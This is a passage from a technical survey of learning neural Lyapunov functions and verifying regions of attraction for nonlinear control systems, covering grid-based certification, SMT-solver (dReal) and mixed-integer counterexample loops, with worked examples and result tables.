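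Later work, including *Lyapunov-Net* (2021) and *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025), also builds Lyapunov conditions into the learned model. *Lyapunov-Net* compares a different positive-by-construction network with two methods that use generic networks and need extra loss terms for positivity. On a synthetic system with 30 state variables, its training loss fell much faster than theirs. This suggests that positivity by construction makes training easier, but a low loss on samples does not prove that the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout the 30-dimensional state space.

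### How the certified set grows

If the true ROA were known, finding a V of the right shape would be a classification problem. States inside the ROA would be labeled y = +1 and states outside it y = −1, and training would aim for V < 1 at the inside states and V > 1 at the outside ones. The threshold 1 is arbitrary, since multiplying V by a positive constant doesn't change the shapes of its sublevel sets.

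The true ROA is not known, so Richards and colleagues estimate the labels from the part certified so far. The controller stays fixed throughout. Each round of their algorithm has these steps:

1. Find the largest level c such that the Lipschitz check passes at every grid point with V ≤ c. To do this, go through the grid in order of increasing V and stop at the first failure.
2. Draw a batch of random states from the larger set V ≤ αc, where α is a constant greater than 1.
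3. Simulate the closed loop from each of these states for T steps.
4. Give a state the label +1 if its trajectory ends in the certified set V ≤ c, and −1 otherwise.
5. Update the network's weights by gradient descent on the loss below.
6. Return to step 1 with the new V.

If the certificate and the simulation are correct, a positive label is reliable. The simulated trajectory ends in a set from which every state converges, so its starting state does too. A negative label can be wrong, because the trajectory may just need more time to reach that set.

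Suppose the certified set for the same scalar system is |x| ≤ 0.6 and the batch comes from |x| ≤ 1.2. After one unit of simulated time, every state up to about 0.898 has reached the certified set. States between 0.898 and 1 get the label −1 although they converge. With two units, the limit moves out to 0.984. States beyond 1 never converge, so they always get the correct label. A longer simulation therefore lets the set grow further in one round but takes more computation.

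For one state, the loss is

max(0, −y(1 − V(x))) + λ · (y + 1)/2 · max(0, ΔV(x)).

The first term penalizes misclassification. A safe state where V = 1.3 adds 0.3 to the penalty, so training lowers V there and expands the set V ≤ 1 towards that state. An unsafe state where V = 0.6 adds 0.4, so training raises V there. Correctly classified states add nothing, even if they are close to the boundary. Richards and colleagues chose not to require a margin because safe and unsafe states can lie arbitrarily close together.

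The second term, weighted by λ, applies a penalty where V doesn't decrease along trajectories. The factor (y + 1)/2 is 1 for safe states and 0 for unsafe ones, because V doesn't have to decrease outside the ROA. Without the second term, the network could learn the right boundary while V still increased along trajectories inside it, and step 1 would then certify very little.

The algorithm only needs to compute the next state from the current one and have a bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the dynamics can include kinks, lookup tables or a neural controller. From 2024, other methods again used simulation to expand the level set, with stronger verifiers.

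### The pendulum experiment

Richards and colleagues tested the method on one system, an inverted pendulum with two state variables and a time step of 0.01 seconds. They used an LQR controller with its torque clipped at a fixed limit. Beyond a certain angle, the maximum torque is too weak to stop the pendulum from falling.

The network had three layers of 64 tanh units. With the parameterization above and the small G that Richards and colleagues used, it had 4,352 free weights, compared with 3 coefficients for a quadratic V in two variables. They took 10 gradient steps per round, set λ to 1,000 and divided the decrease penalty by V(x). The division gives more weight to states near the equilibrium, where V and ΔV are both close to zero and the decrease condition tended to fail during training.

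After 18 rounds, the certified set had taken the shape of the true ROA and covered most of it. Its growth was uneven, and the certified level c moved both up and down on its way towards 1. The true ROA was estimated by simulating the system from every point on a grid, which is practical only in low dimensions.

The network certified more of the region of attraction than either classical baseline. The quadratic Lyapunov function from LQR could certify only an ellipse. The sum-of-squares function, a degree-six polynomial with up to 25 coefficients, had level sets that could have matched the region more closely than an ellipse, but it certified only a small set.

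The SOS program needs polynomial dynamics. A Taylor polynomial can stand in for the sine in the pendulum's equation, but no single polynomial describes clipping, which has a kink at the torque limit. Richards and colleagues therefore left the limit out and computed V for a pendulum whose controller can apply any torque. At large angles such a controller pushes much harder than the real one, so V can decrease there in the unclipped system and increase in the clipped one. When they then looked for the largest safe sublevel set under the real dynamics, V already failed to decrease at a low level, which limited the size of the set.

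This comparison is a little unfair to SOS. A clipped linear controller is either at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in the linear range between them. Each of these regimes has polynomial dynamics once a polynomial replaces the sine, so one could write a separate SOS condition for each. The experiment did not include this variant, so although it shows that the neural method handles saturation without special treatment, it does not show that SOS must fail on this pendulum.

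### What the method guarantees

Every set that passes the check is a subset of the true ROA if the Lipschitz constants are valid upper bounds, the dynamics are correct and a separate argument covers the states near the equilibrium. This guarantee holds even if gradient descent produces a bad V, in which case the next check certifies a smaller set. The earlier set remains valid because the controller hasn't changed, so the union of all certified sets is also a certified ROA.

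The code doesn't always meet these conditions strictly. The later pendulum example in *safe learning*, which uses a quadratic V, takes the slope of V at each grid point as the local Lipschitz constant. The slope can be slightly larger elsewhere in the same cell, so the result is only a close approximation to a proof. The experiments with partly unknown dynamics in 2016 and 2017 also used simpler uncertainty bounds than the theory requires. For the 2017 experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues note that their bound holds with high probability at each state separately, rather than at all states jointly.

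The certified set is not guaranteed to grow from one round to the next, or ever to reach the true ROA. Gradient descent can get stuck, and the loss penalizes violations of the decrease condition but does not rule them out.

Richards and colleagues also draw a new batch after every gradient step, so a state where V fails to decrease affects only one weight update before it is discarded. If the failures fill 0.1 percent of the sampled set and each batch has 100 states, there is a 37 percent chance that all ten batches in a round miss them. Even if a batch hits the failing region, later steps can undo the correction without penalty until another sample lands there.

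The grid check in step 1 finds such states systematically, since it stops at the first grid point that fails. That point, which keeps c from rising, is often a genuine counterexample. But the algorithm passes only the level c to the next training step, not the state itself. The polynomial loops of 2014 and 2017 had already kept each counterexample as a lasting constraint, and later neural methods did something similar by storing counterexamples in a buffer.

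## An SMT solver as the source of counterexamples, 2019 to 2022

In 2018, Richards and colleagues used a grid to find states where their Lyapunov neural network failed, but did not train on those states. A year later, Chang and colleagues introduced Neural Lyapunov Control, which replaced the grid with a solver that can check a whole region and added every failing state the solver returned to the training set. They also trained the controller together with V, whereas Richards and colleagues had kept the controller fixed.

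### Training the controller and V together

The polynomial loops could not easily learn a Lyapunov function and a controller at once. For example, if the system is x' = x + u, with V = cx² and u = −kx where c and k are unknown, then V' = 2c(1 − k)x². This contains the product ck, so a counterexample no longer gives a linear inequality in the unknowns. Gradient descent only needs the derivatives of V' with respect to c and k, so the product causes no special difficulty.

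Chang and colleagues represent V as a network with tanh activations. They rule out ReLU because its slope jumps at zero, and the solver needs a formula for V' that holds everywhere. They train V and the controller together in the learner-verifier loop from the first section, with the solver as the verifier. The loop starts from the LQR controller, a V with random weights, and 500 or 1,000 random states. Each round updates both V and the controller by gradient descent on the empirical Lyapunov risk.

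The counterexamples are stored without labels. At each training step, the loss recomputes whether V violates the Lyapunov conditions at those states, so they remain useful as V and the controller change. Starting the controller from the LQR solution is important because Chang and colleagues found it hard to learn good controllers from random weights.

An optional term in the loss is meant to enlarge the ROA. As printed, it is the average of |x| − αV(x) over the training states. Since |x| doesn't depend on the network, minimizing this term only rewards large values of V. *Augmented Neural Lyapunov Control* (Grande, Peruffo and colleagues, 2023) squares the difference instead, which pulls V towards |x|/α. The sublevel sets of |x|/α are balls, which fit well inside a ball-shaped region of interest.

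### What the solver's two answers mean

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. Chang and colleagues use dReal, which accepts sines, exponentials and tanh as well as polynomials. They give it the negation of the Lyapunov conditions:

x₁² + … + x_n² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V'(x) ≥ 0),

with x restricted to the region of interest. The first part leaves out a small ball around the equilibrium.

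dReal works on boxes. For each box it computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on V and V'. If these show that no state in the box can satisfy the formula, it discards the box, and otherwise it splits the box and tries again. Without some tolerance this might never end. As El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, explains, the general problem with nonlinear functions is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. dReal makes it decidable by allowing an error δ, although the worst-case time still grows very quickly with the size of the problem.

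With this tolerance, dReal gives one of two answers. "Unsatisfiable" means that the formula has no solution. "Delta-satisfiable" means only that a slightly weakened formula has one, in which, for example, V' ≥ −δ replaces V' ≥ 0. This leaves three possible situations:

- If V really fails somewhere, dReal must answer "delta-satisfiable".
- If V passes everywhere by more than δ, dReal must answer "unsatisfiable".
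- If V passes everywhere but somewhere by less than δ, dReal may give either answer.

This property is called delta-completeness. In the earlier scalar system x' = −x + x³ with V = x², on the box [−0.9, 0.9] and with δ = 0.01, V' is about −0.005 at x = 0.05. V decreases there, but at a rate below δ, so dReal may return 0.05 as a counterexample.

Such a false counterexample can't lead the loop to accept a bad V, because the loop stops only on "unsatisfiable", and that answer is exact for any δ. But it can waste a lot of time. At x = 0.05 the decrease condition holds, so the loss and its gradient are zero. Training on this state therefore doesn't change V, and dReal may return the same state in the next round. Grande and colleagues warn that the loop can repeat forever. Training with a margin, so that V' must be below some negative number, can make the loss positive at such a state, and training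 can then change V. A smaller δ also helps, but dReal may then have to split the region into many more boxes.

### The ball around the equilibrium

dReal has the same trouble near the equilibrium as the grid check of 2018, because V' tends to zero there. In the scalar example with δ = 0.01, it may reject V at any state within about 0.07 of the equilibrium. Reducing δ to 0.0001 shrinks this zone to 0.007, but a box that contains the equilibrium can never pass, however small it is.

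With a generic tanh network the problem is worse, because the decrease condition usually does fail near the equilibrium. Suppose V has a small nonzero gradient g at the origin. Near the origin, V' is approximately g·Ax, where A is the matrix of the linearized closed loop. This changes sign when x becomes −x, so if V decreases along trajectories on one side of the equilibrium, it increases on the other. Only a gradient of exactly zero avoids this, and gradient descent rarely produces one.

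*Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix* lists the trained weights, so readers can check this for the pendulum. At the equilibrium, the slope of V in the direction of the angle is about 0.007. V is about 0.21 there, although it should be zero. The loss penalizes a nonzero V(0), but the solver's formula doesn't test whether V(0) is zero.

Leaving out the ball makes the check possible and makes V(0) matter less. As with the grid check, every trajectory that starts in the certified set must reach the ball, but the check doesn't prove what happens afterwards. For example, the function V = x² for the system x' = x(0.01 − x²) has V' = 2x²(0.01 − x²), so it passes the check on [−1, 1] when the ball |x| < 0.2 is left out. But the equilibrium at 0 is unstable, and every trajectory that starts elsewhere in this interval converges to 0.1 or −0.1.

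The state may also leave the ball again. If the smallest sublevel set that contains the ball fits inside the checked region, the state then stays in that set, but the set can be much larger than the ball. For V = x² + 100y² and a ball of radius 0.1, it reaches x = ±1. The proved property, that the state ends up near the equilibrium and stays near it, is often called practical stability. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) later proved a discrete-time version.

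Chang and colleagues regard disturbances inside the ball as physically insignificant. This is reasonable when the ball is very small, but theirs sometimes was not. The formula compares ε with the squared distance, so their training value of 0.25 excludes a ball of radius 0.5. They then rechecked the results with ε = 0.04 for the pendulum and 0.01 for the other systems, which reduced the radius to 0.2 and 0.1. For a two-link robot, the whole checked region had a radius of 0.5, so that result depends entirely on the recheck. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* warns that the unchecked ball can lead to "fake results" and a controller that fails to stabilize the system.

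### The 2019 experiments

Each V was a tiny network with one hidden layer of four or six tanh units and a tanh output. It had 25 weights for the pendulum and 49 for the ducted fan. All the published controllers are linear, although the appendix calls most of them neural. The table gives the results, with times presumably in seconds.

| System | States | Hidden units | Radius of checked region | Training time | dReal time | Conditions relaxed |
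| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 6 | 6 | 25.5 | 0.6 | no |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 2 | 6 | 0.8 | 36.3 | 0.2 | no |
| Two-link robot balancing | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 6,000 | 458 | yes |
| Ducted fan, hovering | 6 | 6 | not given | 1,455 | 51 | yes |
| Three-link robot balancing | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | not given | not given | yes |

The last column matters most. For every system with more than two states, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions after training converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal. If a relaxed condition allows V to rise slowly at some states, the convergence argument no longer works there. Only the two systems with two states therefore have the full guarantee outside the ball.

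Chang and colleagues report ROAs three to six times larger than those from LQR. For the pendulum, the ROA from sum-of-squares programming was an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2, while V passed the check throughout the region of interest, a disc of radius 6. The certified ROA is only the largest sublevel set of V inside that disc, however. When Wu and colleagues ran the method on a disc of the same size, the certified ROA had an average area of 11, about a tenth of the disc's area.

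The pendulum comparison measures how large a region each V can certify. The learned controller is u = −23.17θ − 6.80θ', with no torque limit, while gravity's torque never exceeds 0.74 newton-metres. The controller is stronger than gravity at every angle, and an energy argument shows that the pendulum returns from every starting state. The same is true of any linear controller that stabilizes this pendulum. Since the true ROA is the whole plane in each case, the comparison does not show which controller can recover from a bigger push.

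Chang and colleagues show trajectories escaping from the sum-of-squares region, but they also report that the sum-of-squares V passed dReal's check. This is puzzling, because no trajectory can leave a sublevel set of V that lies inside the region where V passed. Perhaps the region they drew extends beyond the one dReal checked, or they generated the trajectories with a different controller.

### Exact solvers and automatic translation

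Abate and colleagues, whose loop served as the example in the first section, worked on systems with no free input. Unlike the network in Neural Lyapunov Control, theirs has polynomial activations, such as the squares in that example, so V is a polynomial too. If the dynamics are also polynomial, so is V', and an algebraic solver such as Z3 can decide exactly whether any state violates the Lyapunov conditions. The check then needs no δ and produces no false counterexamples. In principle, the solver can check every state except the equilibrium itself.

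Polynomial activations bring back some of the limits of the polynomial loops, since each squaring layer doubles the degree of V. An exact polynomial solver also can't handle sines in the dynamics or tanh units in the controller. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, note that algebraic solvers can cover unbounded regions for polynomial systems, while solvers like dReal need a bounded region.

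Either kind of solver needs V and V' as written formulas, but the learner stores arrays of numbers. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* criticizes the need to extract the weights and code the network, its derivative, the dynamics and the controller again by hand. Fossil, a software tool that Abate, Ahmed and three colleagues released in 2021, automates the whole loop, with a component called the translator to convert between the arrays and the formulas. It produces both Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates, which are functions that prove a system never enters an unsafe set. Fossil 2.0 (2024) added controller synthesis and support for discrete-time systems. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) covers this wider use of certificates.

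The solver works on the translated formula, so its speed depends on the translation, and a wider or deeper network makes the formula longer. A translator can simplify the formula by rounding the weights. Rounding V is harmless because any V that passes the check is a valid proof, but rounding the controller changes the closed loop, so the engineer must deploy the rounded version.

Each solver call may involve a long search and returns only one state. Abate and colleagues add a cluster of states around it, which gives the learner more training data per call. Grande and colleagues also save calls by training until V satisfies the conditions at every stored state, then testing it on a grid, and calling dReal only if the grid contains no violation.

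### When the dynamics are unknown

A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer pointed out that Neural Lyapunov Control did not handle unknown dynamics, such as those of a real robot. Ruikun Zhou, Thanin Quartz, Hans De Sterck and Jun Liu addressed this gap in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022). They train a network f̂ to predict x' from measurements, then learn V and a controller for f̂. A proof about f̂ does not by itself cover the real system f, so they include a bound on the difference between f̂ and f in the decrease condition.

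Suppose the model's error is at most β throughout the region. Then

V' = ∇V·f = ∇V·f̂ + ∇V·(f − f̂) ≤ ∇V·f̂ + β|∇V|.

It is therefore enough to check that ∇V·f̂ < −β|∇V|, which involves only known functions.

The bound β comes from Lipschitz constants, much as in the grid check of 2018. If every state is within τ of a measured one, and the model's error at the measured states is at most α, then the error anywhere is at most

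β = α + (L_f + L_f̂)τ,

where L_f and L_f̂ are the Lipschitz constants of the real dynamics and the model. One has to know an upper limit on L_f in advance, because data alone can't rule out a sharp change between two measurements.

For the scalar system on [−1, 1], both constants are about 2. If α = 0.02 and τ = 0.02, then β = 0.1, and about 50 evenly spaced measurements are enough. With V = x², the condition becomes |x| − |x|³ > 0.1, which holds when |x| is between about 0.101 and 0.946. The proof must therefore exclude a ball of radius about 0.1 because of model error alone, even if the solver is perfect. A neighborhood of the equilibrium must be excluded in any dimension, because the condition can hold only where |f̂| is larger than β, and f̂ tends to zero at the equilibrium. The same spacing in four dimensions would require more than six million measurements.

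Hu and colleagues (August 2026) avoid this by making the stronger assumption that f is a weighted sum of known functions and only the weights are unknown. If the measurements are noise-free and varied enough, linear algebra recovers the weights exactly, and the rest of the problem is the same as for known dynamics. For the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three states, they use six functions and 300 measurements. If the measurements are noisy, they add terms to the decrease condition so that it holds for every set of weights consistent with the data.

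After each round of training, they search for violations with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes little compute. PGD moves a state step by step towards a larger violation and clips it back into the region. In one example they add a particle swarm, a group of moving search points that needs no gradients. They start 30 percent of the searches near the surface of the excluded ball, where dReal is most likely to reject V. They call dReal, with δ = 0.0001, only when the search finds no violations.

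They also try to prove convergence inside the excluded ball, using a separate quadratic function zᵀPz based on the linearized closed loop, where z is the rescaled state. The linear part of the dynamics makes this function fall at a rate of at least λ|z|², for some constant λ > 0. The nonlinear remainder can raise it at a rate of at most K|z|³, where K depends on the second derivatives of the dynamics. The function therefore decreases wherever 0 < |z| < λ/K. If one of its sublevel sets contains the excluded ball and lies within the region |z| < λ/K, every trajectory that enters the ball converges to the equilibrium.

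They report full certificates for two three-state systems, the Lorenz system and a magnetically levitated iron ball, using one hidden layer of 80 tanh units for V and another for the controller. The excluded radius was 0.1 for the Lorenz system, where the local argument holds up to 0.83, and 0.04 for the ball, where it holds up to 0.062.

The local argument, as they carry it out, is not quite a proof. They estimate the second derivatives by taking the largest value over many sampled states, which can miss the true maximum. They also sample only inside the excluded ball, although the argument needs the bound on a somewhat larger set. A guaranteed bound on that larger set would fix both problems. The Lorenz example leaves plenty of room for this, but the other example leaves much less.

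### Reproducing the results, and going beyond two dimensions

Grande and colleagues describe three recurring problems with the 2019 method. It usually needs a precomputed LQR controller. Training sometimes gets stuck, and the user has to restart the networks. And dReal often returns several similar counterexamples in a row, so the training set fills up with states from one small area and V gets worse elsewhere.

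Some of the published details are also hard to reuse. The controllers in the appendix set both inputs to the ducted fan to zero at the equilibrium. Nothing in the printed equations then balances gravity, and the fan falls, so the equations presumably omit a constant thrust. Chang and colleagues seem not to have published a reply to any of the later criticisms.

Wu and colleagues ran both the 2019 method and Zhou and colleagues' method with ten random seeds each. The region of attraction (ROA) is given as an area averaged over all seeds, and a seed counts as zero if verification fails.

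| Task | Method | Radius of checked region | Mean time (seconds) | Mean ROA | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, unlimited torque | Chang and colleagues | 6 | 28 | 11 | 10 of 10 |
| Pendulum, torque limited to 6 | Chang and colleagues | 6 | 519 | 13 | 2 of 10 |
| Pendulum, torque limited to 6 | Zhou and colleagues | 4 | 821 | 1 | 3 of 10 |
| Path tracking | Chang and colleagues | 1 | 109 | 0.5 | 10 of 10 |
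| Path tracking | Chang and colleagues | 1.5 | 151 | 1.4 | 8 of 10 |
| Path tracking | Zhou and colleagues | 0.8 | 925 | 0.1 | 1 of 10 |

The first row closely matches the original training time but does not reproduce the advantage over LQR. In the same comparison, an LQR controller and its quadratic V certified an area of 14, more than the neural method's average of 11 but less than the 22 from its best run. Few runs succeeded under the torque limit, but the best of them certified an area of 66. The comparison is a little unfair to Zhou and colleagues, whose method also has to learn the dynamics.

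Neither method verified anything on the two larger systems, a pole balanced on a cart (four states) and a planar drone (six states). Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to dReal, which became extremely slow after some rounds. In one run, the 2019 method completed 167 dReal checks in two hours on the cart, about one every 43 seconds, and 394 in 24 hours on the drone, about one every three and a half minutes.

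The drone result is harder to interpret because the task may have been too difficult. Wu and colleagues reported that their own method solved it, but Yang and colleagues found that a coding error had made the checked region much smaller than intended. Once the error was fixed, training no longer succeeded.

Wu and colleagues put dReal into their own training loop, which finds most counterexamples by gradient search and so needs far fewer solver calls. The loop solved the pendulum in six seconds but still did not succeed on the cart within two hours. They also used dReal to check the quadratic V from LQR on the cart, with no neural network involved. For states whose largest coordinate was between 0.1 and 0.15, dReal returned no result in two hours. Small networks alone would therefore not have solved the problem, because the cart's four-dimensional equations were already too hard for dReal.

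## Exact counterexamples from mixed-integer programs, 2020 to 2021

dReal needs many small boxes because it has to bound curved functions, such as sines and tanh, on each of them. In 2020, two research groups worked instead with systems and neural networks made of linear pieces. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear on each one, apart from a constant. A mixed-integer program (MIP), an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can describe such a network exactly. Solving the program gives the state where V violates the decrease condition most.

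### From one neuron to the worst state

A ReLU neuron computes y = max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Suppose z lies between a negative number l and a positive number h. The neuron is then equivalent to four linear constraints and a variable b that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ hb, y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

Let l = −4 and h = 2. If b = 1, the second and fourth constraints give y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If b = 0, the first and third give y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. So b indicates whether the neuron is on. If the bounds show that z can't change sign, the neuron is always on or always off and needs no b. In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) prove that applying the same constraints layer by layer reproduces a whole network.

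A one-dimensional system shows how the search works. Let

x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + ReLU(x_t − 1) + u_t,

with V = |x|, which is itself ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Without control, x = 2 is a second equilibrium, and larger states move away from zero. To find the worst state between −3 and 3, the solver maximizes the change in V over one step.

For negative x, the neuron is off and V halves at each step. For x ≥ 0, V changes by y − 0.5x, where y = ReLU(x − 1). The solver first lets b take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program and can only raise the maximum. With the bounds −4 and 2, this relaxed maximum is 1, at x = 0, although V doesn't change at all there. The solver therefore tries both values of b:

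- With b = 0, y is 0 and x is at most 1. The largest change in V is 0, at the equilibrium.
- With b = 1, y is x − 1 and x is at least 1. V changes by 0.5x − 1, and the largest change is 0.5, at x = 3.

The worst state is x = 3. With many neurons, these choices form a tree, and the solver discards a branch once its relaxed maximum is no higher than the best value found so far. Tighter bounds on z let it discard branches sooner. In the example, x − 1 never falls below −1 when x is between 0 and 3, so l can be −1 instead of −4. The relaxed maximum is then 0.5, at x = 3 and b = 1, so the solver doesn't need to split.

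An SMT solver could have returned any state from 2 to 3, such as 2.01, where V rises by only 0.005. With a tolerance of 0.01, dReal could even return 1.99, where V falls. The MIP solver returns 3 and a measure of how far V is from passing, 0.5, which training can then reduce.

Finding this extra information takes time, as it did in the polynomial loops. One violating state is enough to reject V, but the solver has to search the rest of the tree to prove that no other state is worse.

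### Keeping V positive near the equilibrium

In *Counter-example guided synthesis of neural network Lyapunov functions for piecewise linear systems*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2020) used this worst violation as the training loss for V. They studied piecewise linear systems with no free input, and V was a network of leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. Earlier optimization methods for piecewise Lyapunov functions required the user to divide the state space into pieces in advance. Here, training adjusts the boundaries between the pieces along with the values of V. They used the method to prove global exponential stability for systems in continuous and discrete time.

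A year later, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) added a controller in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*. Unlike the linear controllers of 2019, it is a neural network, and they trained it together with V. A third network, which they fitted to simulated data beforehand, represents the dynamics. They clipped the controller's output to the actuator limits. Two ReLU units can express this clipping exactly, so the proof includes the limits.

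A plain ReLU network makes a poor V near the equilibrium. The equilibrium usually lies inside one of the network's linear pieces, where a nonzero slope makes V negative on one side. Dai and colleagues therefore define

V(x) = φ(x) − φ(x*) + |R(x − x*)|₁,

where φ is the network, x* is the equilibrium, and the 1-norm |·|₁ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. The matrix R is trained too, in a form that keeps it from mapping any nonzero vector to zero.

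In one dimension, suppose φ has slope 0.3 at x* = 0. Then φ(x) − φ(0) = 0.3x, which is negative for x < 0. Adding 0.5|x| gives 0.8x on the right and 0.2|x| on the left, so V is positive on both sides. The added term guarantees positivity only if R is large enough compared with the slope, and farther out φ may still pull V below zero. The solver therefore has to check two conditions over the box:

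- V(x) ≥ ε₁|R(x − x*)|₁
- V(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t) ≤ −ε₂V(x_t)

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are small positive constants. The first condition replaces V > 0 because MIP solvers can't handle strict inequalities. This loses no generality, since any positive piecewise-linear V satisfies the condition when multiplied by a large enough constant.

Both sides of each condition are zero at the equilibrium, so this check can include that point, unlike dReal's. Because the pieces are linear, the violation of the second condition near the equilibrium is proportional to distance along any given direction. If it is negative a short way out, it is therefore negative at every point between there and the equilibrium.

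In practice, Dai and colleagues stop training when the worst violation is around 10⁻⁶. On its own, this guarantees that V decreases only at states where ε₂V is larger than that tolerance. Covering the remaining states would require a separate check that the violation is clearly negative on a small surface around the equilibrium.

### Two ways to train on the solver's answer

Dai and colleagues compare two training methods. The first is the usual counterexample loop, with a separate training set for each condition. After each check, the solver adds the worst state and any other violating states it found during the search.

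The second method keeps no training set. It treats the worst violation as a function of the network parameters θ and minimizes it directly:

min over θ of [ max over x of (positivity violation) + max over x of (decrease violation) ].

To get a gradient, it solves both inner problems, fixes every binary variable at its optimal value and keeps only the constraints that hold with equality. This leaves a system of linear equations, A(θ)s = d(θ), where s contains the state and the neurons' outputs. The worst violation is then an explicit function of θ that ordinary backpropagation can differentiate. The gradient is undefined at parameters where a tiny change would switch a neuron or move the optimum to a different set of constraints.

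On the one-dimensional system, the min-max method needs three solver calls and the first method needs two. Let the controller be u = −k·ReLU(x − 1), starting from k = 0. At the worst state, x = 3, V changes by 0.5 − 2k, so the gradient with respect to k is −2. With a step size of 0.1, the min-max method moves to k = 0.2, where the worst violation is 0.1, still at x = 3. The next step gives k = 0.4, and the solver finds no violation. The first method stores x = 3 after one call, takes the same two steps without the solver, and then calls it once more to confirm the result.

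One stored state is enough here because the problem has one dimension. The table shows results for larger systems. A quadrotor is a drone with four propellers, and the 2D version moves in a vertical plane. The neuron counts include V's neurons twice because the program evaluates V at both the current and the next state.

| System | States | Hidden neurons in the program | Adding counterexamples | Min-max |
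| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 46 | 8.4 seconds | 224 seconds |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 72 | 948 seconds | 1,005 seconds |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 116 | no result after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

The second row understates the first method's average time because it leaves out two of the ten runs, which timed out after six hours. Counting each as six hours would raise the average to about 5,100 seconds, five times the min-max figure.

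Dai and colleagues suspect that the first method overfits. A limited number of counterexamples covers very little of a 12-dimensional state space, so training can remove the violations at those points while creating large ones elsewhere. On the 2D quadrotor, the loss fluctuated wildly with stored counterexamples but fell steadily with min-max training. They call the comparison inconclusive, and the 3D result comes from only three runs.

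These times are for fairly small regions. To reach larger ones, the researchers trained on a small box first, then started training on the next box from the resulting networks. For the pendulum, both methods then handled every angle and angular velocities up to 5 within three hours. For the 2D quadrotor, a large box took a day, compared with 20 minutes for a small one.

In 10,000 simulations of the 2D quadrotor, the neural controller reached the target from 9,996 starting states and the LQR controller from 8,078. The neural controller succeeded everywhere that LQR did. LQR failed where its commands exceeded the thrust the propellers could provide, and many of those failures disappeared when Dai and colleagues raised the thrust limit.

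The certified ROA is smaller than these results suggest. It is a level set of V, and a third MIP finds the level by minimizing V over the boundary of the checked box. Many simulated trajectories that started outside this set also converged for the pendulum. Training did nothing to enlarge the set, and Dai and colleagues suggest searching for V and the level together, as Richards and colleagues had done.

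Taking the minimum over the boundary also leaves a small gap in the guarantee, because a discrete step can jump over the edge of the box. If V dips below the chosen level somewhere outside the box, a trajectory could land there, in a region the solver has not checked. Chen and colleagues avoid this by taking the minimum of V over the part of the model's domain outside the region of interest.

### A loop that has to end

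In *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) study systems whose dynamics are linear plus a constant on each piece. They start with a ReLU controller already trained, typically to imitate model predictive control (MPC), and search only for a quadratic Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx.

If the closed loop moves a state x to f(x), the decrease condition at x is

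f(x)ᵀPf(x) − xᵀPx < 0.

This is linear in the entries of P, so each counterexample rules out the candidates on one side of a hyperplane, as in the polynomial loops of 2017. The violation is quadratic in x, so the verifier has to solve a mixed-integer quadratic program. This is harder than a mixed-integer linear program because the solver also has to split the ranges of continuous variables.

The next candidate is the analytic center of the remaining set, the point that maximizes the product of the gaps to all the constraints. For a single number p between 0 and 1, the product p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5. If a cut requires p < 0.5, the center moves to about 0.21. The analytic center suits the problem because it can handle the requirement that P be positive definite.

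The loop finds a valid V after at most on the order of n³/ε² solver calls, where n is the number of states. The theorem assumes that

- the valid matrices P form a convex set, which holds here because every state imposes a linear constraint;
- this set contains a ball of radius ε, so V would survive small changes to P;
- the eigenvalues of P lie between 0 and 1, which rescaling can always arrange.

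The proof adds up the negative logarithms of all the gaps. The center minimizes this total, so the total there is no larger than at the middle of the valid ball. The middle of the ball is at least ε away from every cut, so the total after k cuts is at most roughly k·log(1/ε). But k cuts through a bounded set must leave some narrow gaps, which raise the total above roughly (k/2)·log(k/n³). The two bounds are equal at k = n³/ε², so the loop must stop before then.

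Halving ε quadruples this limit but adds only about six rounds per coefficient to the limit for the ellipsoid method that Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan used. The difference hardly mattered in the experiments, because the loop never took more than 20 rounds.

Quadratic functions alone would often be too restrictive, so *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) also builds V from future states. At order 1, V is a quadratic function of (x, f(x)), at order 2 of (x, f(x), f(f(x))), and so on. V then has as many pieces as the dynamics require but stays linear in P, so the guarantee still holds. However, the verifier needs another copy of the dynamics for each extra step.

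| System | Controller | V | Rounds | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-state linear system | network, 30 neurons | quadratic | 10 | 10 seconds |
| Same system, larger region | network, 30 neurons | order 1 | 5 | 51 seconds |
| Pendulum next to an elastic wall | network, 40 neurons | quadratic | 10 | 10 seconds |
| Same pendulum, larger region | network, 40 neurons | order 1 | 9 | 124 seconds |
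| Second two-state linear system, 211 binaries per step | MPC | order 2 | 14 | 4,380 seconds |
| Same problem, 64 binaries per step | MPC | order 2 | 20 | 369 seconds |
| Four-state linear system | MPC | order 1 | 9 | 681 seconds |

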